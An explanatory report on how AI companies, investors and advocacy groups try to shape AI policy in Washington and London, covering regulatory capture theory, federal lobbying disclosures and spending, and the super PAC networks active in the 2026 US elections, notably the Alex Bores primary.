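# How AI companies and think tanks influence AI policy in the United States and Britain

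## What does influence on AI policy mean, and who seeks it?

AI companies, their investors and wealthy donors try to shape the rules that governments write for artificial intelligence. In Washington and London they lobby officials, pay for research and hire people who used to work in government. In the United States they also spend heavily on elections.

Two camps seeking to influence AI policy opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and the lead sponsor of New York's AI transparency law. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the president of OpenAI, opposed him, and groups that want stricter AI rules supported him. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million, the groups supporting Bores spent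 well over twice that, and he lost by 35% to 39%.

### Terms

Lobbying is contact with officials or legislators meant to influence their decisions. The legal definitions in the United States and Britain are narrower, and they differ from each other. A think tank is an organisation that researches and promotes policy, usually with money from donors, companies or governments. The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies or advocacy groups that its decisions affect. Framing means presenting an issue so that some risks, goals or remedies seem more important than others. For example, one person may discuss a bill in terms of the race with China, while another discusses the same bill in terms of children's safety.

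In the United States, a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may spend on politics within limits and generally need not name its donors publicly, which is why people call its spending "dark money". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups of both kinds ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It also argues that money on this scale shapes what officials do once elected, though the total alone cannot show this effect.

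### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when rules, or their enforcement, come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The best-known version of the idea comes from a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, although his article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for that industry's benefit. He listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to compel people, which no company has: to obtain cash subsidies, to keep out new rivals, to hurt competing products or help complementary ones, and to fix prices. A politically powerful industry will usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because new companies would enter the industry and share the subsidies.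 American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners. Voters cannot vote on every quota, so they elect representatives and give them wide discretion, and an organised industry can influence how they use it.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks and railroads did not. The limits were looser in states that had more trucks on farms, longer rail hauls (so that trucks competed less with trains), and better roads. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fitted the interests of farmers and railroads, but it also fitted the public's interest in protecting weaker roads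 from heavy trucks, so it does not show who brought the limits about. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, put overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University use a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly pushes regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is "deeply insufficient" as proof, because officials may have made a mistake or the benefit may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public. In the chapter on method, *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), they add that policy may match an industry's wishes because of ordinary representation, or because the industry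 and the public want the same thing.

On this view, anyone who claims capture has to offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Very few cases meet this standard. The closest American case Carpenter and Moss can find is the old Civil Aeronautics Board. By Stigler's account, the board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, but Carpenter and Moss still find the industry's causal role hard to prove.

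Stigler worried mainly about industries obtaining regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One of their examples is preemption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. They think weakening is less likely to count as capture when an elected legislature does it than when a regulator does, which matters for AI because much of the debate is about what Congress should do. People in the AI debate raise both concerns. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which is close to Stigler's version. The 17 AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune”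 Policy?* worried mainly about the corrosive version. They feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals, though the interviews don't establish whether any of this has happened.

Carpenter and Moss allow that a union could also capture a regulation, as could activists who value safety more than the general public does. The definition therefore extends beyond industry and could apply to a donor who wants stricter AI rules.

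### Three tests

A claim that money changed an AI rule has to get past three questions:

1. Was there money or access?
2. Did policy move the donor's way?
3. Would it have moved that way anyway?

Spending reports and meeting records can often show who spent money and who met officials. Finding out whether the government did what a donor asked requires comparing a record of the donor's requests with the government's actions. Whether the money changed the outcome is hard to establish, because that depends on what the government would have done if nobody had paid.

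The Manhattan primary shows how hard it is to connect spending to policy, even when nobody disputes the spending. Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, promised on election night not to take cues from either of the "two big AI companies", so it is unclear that any policy changed. The spending may not have decided the race either, since Lasher was the favourite all along, with endorsements from the district's sitting representative and the state's governor and at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Transformer reports an argument that the attack advertisements helped Bores by making the candidate better known.

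Passing all three tests would show influence. Capture needs one thing more, a reasoned case that the public was worse off for the change.

### Who wants what

According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic wants stricter regulation and supports states such as New York and California that have passed tougher laws. Both companies stress that they are independent of the political groups linked to them.

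Leading the Future speaks for much of the first camp. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir; and the AI search company Perplexity. In *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a spokesman says the group wants one national framework that creates American jobs, protects consumers and wins the race against China. The article also reports that a16z has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups. That financial interest doesn't make the group's stated reasons false. Having to follow fifty different state laws would raise costs for a company and its customers.

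There is also a scholarly case for light rules that does not rely on the industry's claims. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that the existing law of fraud, contract and injury can handle most harms from AI, and that statutes written in a hurry for one technology tend to lock in early designs and protect incumbents. Citing Stigler, Dickinson expects the largest technology firms to shape any rules aimed at them, which makes the danger of capture a reason to write fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss think this conclusion is too hasty. They argue that much capture is probably "weak", meaning that special interests have reduced the value of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it. The dispute depends on how badly companies would distort an AI law, which nobody can measure before the law exists.

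The second camp wants stricter rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which need not name its funders and supports candidates who favour safety rules. In its announcement, quoted in Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, the company called for flexible regulation that would keep risks in check and "keep America ahead in the AI race", and complained of the "vast resources" going to the other side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that backs AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Amodei's proposals for legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing by independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of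 frontier development, according to the International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The camp also includes philanthropic funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Some of these donors worry chiefly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects.

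A safety donor can also have a financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic sells frontier models, and a testing regime that it can afford might be a heavier burden for a smaller rival. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who pledged $3.5 million to help Bores, is an investor in Anthropic, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) noted in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Sacks's accusation and many of those against a16z rest on this kind of motive. Carpenter and Moss would treat the motive in both cases only as a reason to start an investigation.

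The companies also disagree about issues that have little to do with safety testing. Amodei has lobbied senators to ban the export of Nvidia's powerful chips to China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales and goes against the Trump administration's policy. It therefore makes little sense to say that "the AI industry" got its way without saying which part of it. The third test also applies to both camps. In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of US adults were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. If a strict law passes, the donors who backed it may simply have wanted what voters already wanted.

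A third set of groups is concerned with harms that AI causes now. Civil rights organisations object to discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Unions object to job losses and surveillance at work, and authors, musicians and publishers object to the unpaid use of their work as training material. These groups also have their own interests, most clearly the copyright owners, who want to be paid. Some have become involved in elections. The boycott campaign QuitGPT says on its page *Bleeding the Future* that it has gathered more than 50 grassroots organisations to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. It associates that money with mass surveillance, the replacement of workers and legal immunity for AI companies. This is an opponent's description, and Leading the Future includes none of these in its own account of its aims.

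### Why officials talk to companies

Officials who write AI rules have to ask somebody how the technology works, and a few companies hold much of that knowledge because they train the models, test them before release and see the failures first. Dickinson cites legal scholarship which finds that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, and that this is one reason they turn to industry experts for guidance. In late November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, telephoned or met Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

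Contact alone is therefore not a sign of misconduct. Wei and colleagues call industry participation an important part of the policy process but warn that it can lead to capture. Whoever explains a technology to a minister also chooses what to stress and what to leave out. A government with its own experts can check what it is told. Britain has such experts in the AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates frontier models, and Burnham consulted it during the same days.

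### Who makes AI policy

Congress can pass laws that bind the whole country and override state laws. It has been slow to do so, and dozens of states have taken up hundreds of proposals of their own, which the Trump administration had tried and failed to block as of February 2026. The main body in the executive branch is now a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability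 of models, and said it would engage with frontier developers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which have all signed a voluntary accord with the administration. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

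The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023, led the British government's work on AI until July 2026. Burnham abolished it when he became prime minister and divided its work, as Ball (2026) describes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. A new unit at Number 10 took over the AI Security Institute. The business department took AI adoption and frontier technologies, and the culture department took the government's AI incubator and sole oversight of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet but is not a full member, and Burnham has chaired a Cabinet committee on AI since the end of November. Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, called the breakup a mistake that Burnham would regret. The technology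 consultant Rachel Coldicutt told Ball that people who work in tech policy would have to speak to three times as many officials as before and rebuild their relationships, which is easier for a company with a large public affairs team than for a small charity.

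## How much do AI companies spend on lobbying in Washington, and on what?

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI broke their own records for federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the three together, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These totals, which the companies report to Congress, cover lobbying on every subject, and the law doesn't require them to say how much they spent on AI.

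### What companies have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to people who receive pay for lobbying the federal government. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company has to register once it meets three conditions:

1. An employee makes more than one lobbying contact, meaning a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official about federal policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and White House staff, and many political appointees in the departments.
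2. The same employee spends at least 20% of working time on lobbying over any three-month period. Research and planning count if their purpose is to support a contact.
3. The company spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Companies and outside firms both have 45 days to register. In one example from the guidance, an employee spends a quarter of her time on a bill and contacts her congressman about it on 1 June, but her company need not register until she contacts him again in August.

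Much contact with officials falls outside these rules. Most career civil servants are not covered officials, so a company can discuss a technical standard with them without making a lobbying contact. Replies to a subpoena don't count either, which would exempt Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses to the civil subpoenas the Federal Trade Commission sent them in autumn 2026. A chief executive who occasionally visits senators will probably stay under the 20% threshold and never be named as a lobbyist, although the cost of the visits still belongs in the company's total.

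Once registered, a company reports its lobbying expenses every quarter to the nearest $10,000, including fees to outside firms. In the same report, it picks codes for general issue areas, describes the specific issues in its own words, and lists its lobbyists and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. Twice a year the company and its lobbyists also report certain political contributions. The company does not have to name the officials it met, give the dates of meetings, say whether it supported or opposed a bill, or divide its spending between issues.

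The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks every year whether lobbyists comply with disclosure rules. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO drew a random sample of 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports that lobbyists had filed for the year to June 2025, and asked for supporting documents. It estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of reports and all the people who lobbied in 80%. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed that a lobbyist used to work in Congress or in certain government posts, so the filings may be an incomplete record of moves from government into lobbying.

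The reported totals are therefore probably reliable for the lobbying they cover. The audit reveals little about unreported lobbying, because the law doesn't require GAO to look for people who failed to register. Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. By December 2025 the US attorney's office in Washington had received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for the previous ten filing years, and lobbyists had since filed in about 46% of those cases. The office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

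### Spending by company

In 2022, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The table shows reported lobbying spending since the start of 2025, in millions of dollars. The figures come mainly from the news site Axios, which covers the filings each quarter. A dash means the coverage gives no figure.

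| Quarter | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 8.0 | – | – | – | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.8 | 3.2 | – | 0.62 | about 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Q1 2026 | 7.1 | 2.9 | about 2.4 | – | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.97 |
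| Q3 2026 | 5.9 | – | – | 2.15 | 1.53 | 2.11 |

The two approximate entries are calculated from growth rates in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Google's and Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2026 is unlikely to be far from usual. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

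Meta spent $8 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025) and less in every quarter since. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million over the whole of 2025, more than any other company in any industry, while Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. The growth has come from newer companies. Meta outspent Anthropic by 22 to 1 at the start of 2025, but by less than 3 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026.

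Some of Anthropic's increase came while the government was taking action against it. In early 2026 the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and it reported lobbying on defence procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million that quarter. Companies hire lobbyists when Washington threatens them, so a rise in spending may be a sign of trouble there and is little evidence of whether officials are listening.

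OpenAI and Anthropic are still mid-sized lobbying spenders by Washington standards. Together they spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the eight largest defence contractors spent $19.68 million. Dozens of smaller AI companies that sell to the military also lobby, and spent more than $10 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026), which cites research by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. These figures exclude campaign spending, which is much larger.

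The company totals are not fully comparable, for two reasons. Issue One puts Alphabet's lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 at $5.3 million, while Axios puts Google's at $3.57 million, probably because Issue One counts more of the group's companies. Infobae notes that Nvidia reports its expenses under a definition in the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

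### Why nobody can isolate the money spent on AI

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 gives one figure for the company's expenses, $890,000, and describes its lobbying under three issue codes.

| Issue code | Issues listed | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Congress, White House | 4 |
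| Copyright, patents and trademarks | AI, copyright | Congress | 2 |
| Science and technology | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Congress, White House, Commerce and Labor departments | 4 |

OpenAI could have spent anywhere from a few thousand dollars to most of its $890,000 lobbying total on copyright. Dividing the total equally between the three codes gives about $297,000 for copyright. Dividing it in proportion to the number of lobbyists listed under each code (two out of ten entries for copyright) gives $178,000. There is no reason to believe either figure, and both leave out the copyright work that OpenAI listed under the computer industry code.

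Microsoft sells many products besides AI, so its lobbying can't all be treated as lobbying on AI policy, as OpenAI's could be. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, examines a report for the last quarter of 2024 by West Front Strategies, an outside firm that Microsoft paid $60,000. Under one code, the firm listed AI together with cloud computing, supply-chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Elsewhere in the report, it listed antitrust and two patent bills. The report therefore shows only that Microsoft paid the firm somewhere between nothing and $60,000 to lobby on AI.

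The best-known estimate of AI lobbying has this problem too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Bloomberg Government searched the firms' reports for a long list of terms, including "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses" as well as "artificial intelligence". It counted all the income on a matching report even when AI was one subject among several, so West Front's whole $60,000 would count as AI money.

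Adding the $130 million to the companies' own totals would count some of the money twice. For example, OpenAI reported spending $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026 and paid an outside firm, Miller Strategies, according to the Revolving Door Project (2026). OpenAI has to include the firm's fee in its $1.02 million, and Miller Strategies has to report the same fee as income. Bloomberg Government left out the reports that companies file for themselves, so its figure excludes what they spend on their own staff.

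Something similar may have happened to another widely reported number. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but those would not change the sum of the same three reports. The total would be higher if it also included the outside firms' reports.

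Lobbying disclosures leave out some of this spending. The AI defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for advice on messaging, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for the company, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

### Counting lobbyists

Counting lobbyists avoids the problem of dividing spending between AI and other issues. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Corporations and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the hiring in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

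Tanglis and O'Grady searched the descriptions in lobbying reports for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". They counted a lobbyist for a given year if at least one description matched. Nine in ten of the 2025 matches mentioned AI by name.

This can overstate the growth, because after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lobbyists had good reason to write "AI" where they might once have written "software" or "automation", even if the work was the same. AI also now comes up in other industries' lobbying. Keenan Austin Reed, the head of the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now has AI embedded in its business. And someone who raised AI in one meeting about a health bill is counted the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Intuit,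 which makes tax and accounting software, comes fourth in the ranking with 51 AI lobbyists, three more than Amazon, but AI probably wasn't the main issue for all of them.

Some of the growth is certainly real, since companies like Anthropic and OpenAI had no lobbyists in 2022. The method can also miss people. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may be about data centres, and that companies argue about data centres before the federal energy regulator in proceedings that don't appear in lobbying reports. Their headcount isn't enough to support their claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, because it can't show why Congress did not pass a law.

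### What the companies lobby on

The reports are more useful as a record of the subjects companies lobby on. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, the chief AI officer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said one reason there are so many subjects is that AI raises questions of export control, infrastructure, defence procurement and legal liability at once, each with its own committees and agencies.

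AI companies often lobby on export controls. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia lobbied on reform of the controls, while Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers offer their products to US buyers before foreign ones, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A year later, Anthropic listed the export controls in another bill, the AI Overwatch Act. The two companies are on opposite sides over chip sales to China, but the words "export controls" in their lobbying reports don't show this. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that one has to look at a company's public positions to find out which side it is on.

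Safety standards now make up a larger share of what AI companies lobby on. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Anthropic reported lobbying on AI safety standards in the second quarter. POGO's total includes more than $2 million from Anthropic, which supports stricter rules, although an advocate of AI regulation told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

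OpenAI repeatedly lists copyright in its quarterly lobbying reports, and AI companies face well-funded opponents on the issue. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid them more than Anthropic or Apple did, according to Bloomberg Government.

AI companies began lobbying on energy because data centres use so much electricity. In late 2025 Amazon reported lobbying on "grid modernization" and Oracle on power generation for AI data centres, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Anthropic has since reported lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay the centres' electricity costs. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from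 $123,000 a year earlier.

Meta and Google also lobby heavily on children's online safety. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) counts at least a dozen federal bills on AI and children's safety in one of Google's quarterly lobbying reports. Anthropic has listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act in its own reports.

State laws are at the centre of the dispute over AI regulation, but lobbying about them is harder to find in the reports. AI companies have lobbied Congress to stop states from regulating AI, so far without success, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. When cainhillier searched the lobbying reports for federal preemption of state laws, nearly everything filed before mid-2025 was about financial institutions.

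## Did money from the AI industry decide races in the 2026 US elections?

Money from the AI industry may have changed the result of one or two close primaries in 2026, but it did not clearly decide any congressional race. Most of it came from two networks: Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, and Public First, which wants stricter ones. Both spent mainly on primaries. Most of Leading the Future's candidates won seats in November, though most of those winners would probably have won anyway.

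### How the networks work

Leading the Future, a super PAC, collects large donations and passes most of the money to its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, and its Republican affiliate, American Mission, which buy the advertisements. This lets the same donors support candidates of both parties with messages suited to each party's voters. The Los Angeles Times reported that American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat, for having worked at Palantir, a contractor to the immigration enforcement agency. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that runs issue campaigns, and Building the Future, a super PAC that began advertising for supporters of data centres in mid-October.

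Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a California Democrat, who lost her Senate primary. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and the strategy looked like a success. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for Fairshake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, are among the biggest donors to both groups.

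Fairshake ran advertisements about whatever issues voters cared about, and the AI groups have copied this too. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that researchers have catalogued more than 175 of the AI groups' advertisements and say most don't discuss AI as a campaign issue. Candidates who win with the help of such advertisements know who paid for them, but have no mandate from voters on AI.

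Public First also has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third, called Public First, supports both. All three sit under Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group led by two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart.

The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. Vlasto wants one national framework but denies opposing all state laws. Carson has fought attempts to override state laws but would accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law.

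Meta runs its own committees, which work on state elections. It announced $45 million for one called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California. By 22 June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, had recorded only $1.9 million of Meta's spending on races.

### Donors and undisclosed money

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs reported raising. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

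Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First Action. It gave $20 million in February and had given $40 million in total by November, according to McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president*. The first gift was made on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic's money can still help indirectly, by paying for staff, polling and issue campaigns that other donors would otherwise have to fund.

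Some of those other donors gave openly to the super PACs. Besides Dario Amodei's $1 million, five other people at Anthropic gave more than $2 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. But most of the super PACs' money came through Public First Action, which does not name its donors. By the end of September it had given about $23 million to its two party affiliates, based on the donor lists in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). If Anthropic's second gift had the same condition as its first, all of that money came from people voters cannot identify.

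Transformer called this ironic because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but Build American AI does not. Critics also object that the network hides where its money goes. In May the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. The complaint alleges that routing payments through them conceals which firms make the advertisements and send the messages.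 Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the payments had passed $30 million by late October.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the two networks range from $23 million to $140 million, mostly because they count different things. Some come from the groups' own statements, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Others come from federal filings. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* examines some of these filings.

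| Network | Amount | Date (2026) | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | over $140m | April | Money the network says it and its affiliates have raised | Axios |
| Leading the Future | $80.8m | November | Donations its super PACs have reported | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future | $52.2m | 14 October | All payments by the lead super PAC, including $47m to other committees | Libnanews |
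| Leading the Future | $37.3m | November | Spending for or against particular candidates | Citation Needed |
| Public First | $80m | June | Money Public First Action says it has raised | Axios |
| Public First | over $63m | November | The group's own figure for its midterm spending | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | $26.4m | 1 December | Spending for or against particular candidates by the two party affiliates | Transformer |

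The gap between $140 million and $80.8 million could be undisclosed money for Build American AI or pledges that donors never paid. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed". The affiliates spend what the lead super PAC sends them, so adding its payments to their spending would count the same dollars twice. Public First's $63 million probably includes issue advertising and contributions to other committees.

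Leading the Future spent about $37 million for or against particular candidates and Public First spent about $26 million, which is the fairest comparison between the two. Neither amount is large for American politics. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### The Bores race

In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress because of his work on the bill that became New York's RAISE Act. Think Big ran advertisements attacking him not over the bill but over the immigration work of Palantir, his former employer. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that one of its founders had donated to Leading the Future.

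By March the network had spent almost $2 million against Bores, and each side had its own poll as evidence that its advertisements were working. Public First's poll had Bores in first place with 20%, one percentage point ahead of Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's poll had Bores on 11% and Lasher on 6%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. A third poll, for the rival candidate George Conway, also had Bores on 11%.

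Both networks then spent far more. Think Big's spending against Bores reached $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him. Citation Needed puts the second figure at $13.2 million. Later spending can't explain the difference, because the primary was in June. The two trackers probably handle late or corrected filings differently. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that other groups that want AI safeguards also helped Bores, bringing his support to about $19 million and the total for both sides to $27 million.

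Bores lost by 35% to 39%. The $8 million spent on attacking him may have made the four-point difference, but the attacks also brought him about twice as much money in support, and a great deal of attention. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If that's right, he would probably have done worse had neither side spent anything. But the polls don't show whether the spending helped him, because Lasher's support rose even more than Bores's, and many voters may have made up their minds late.

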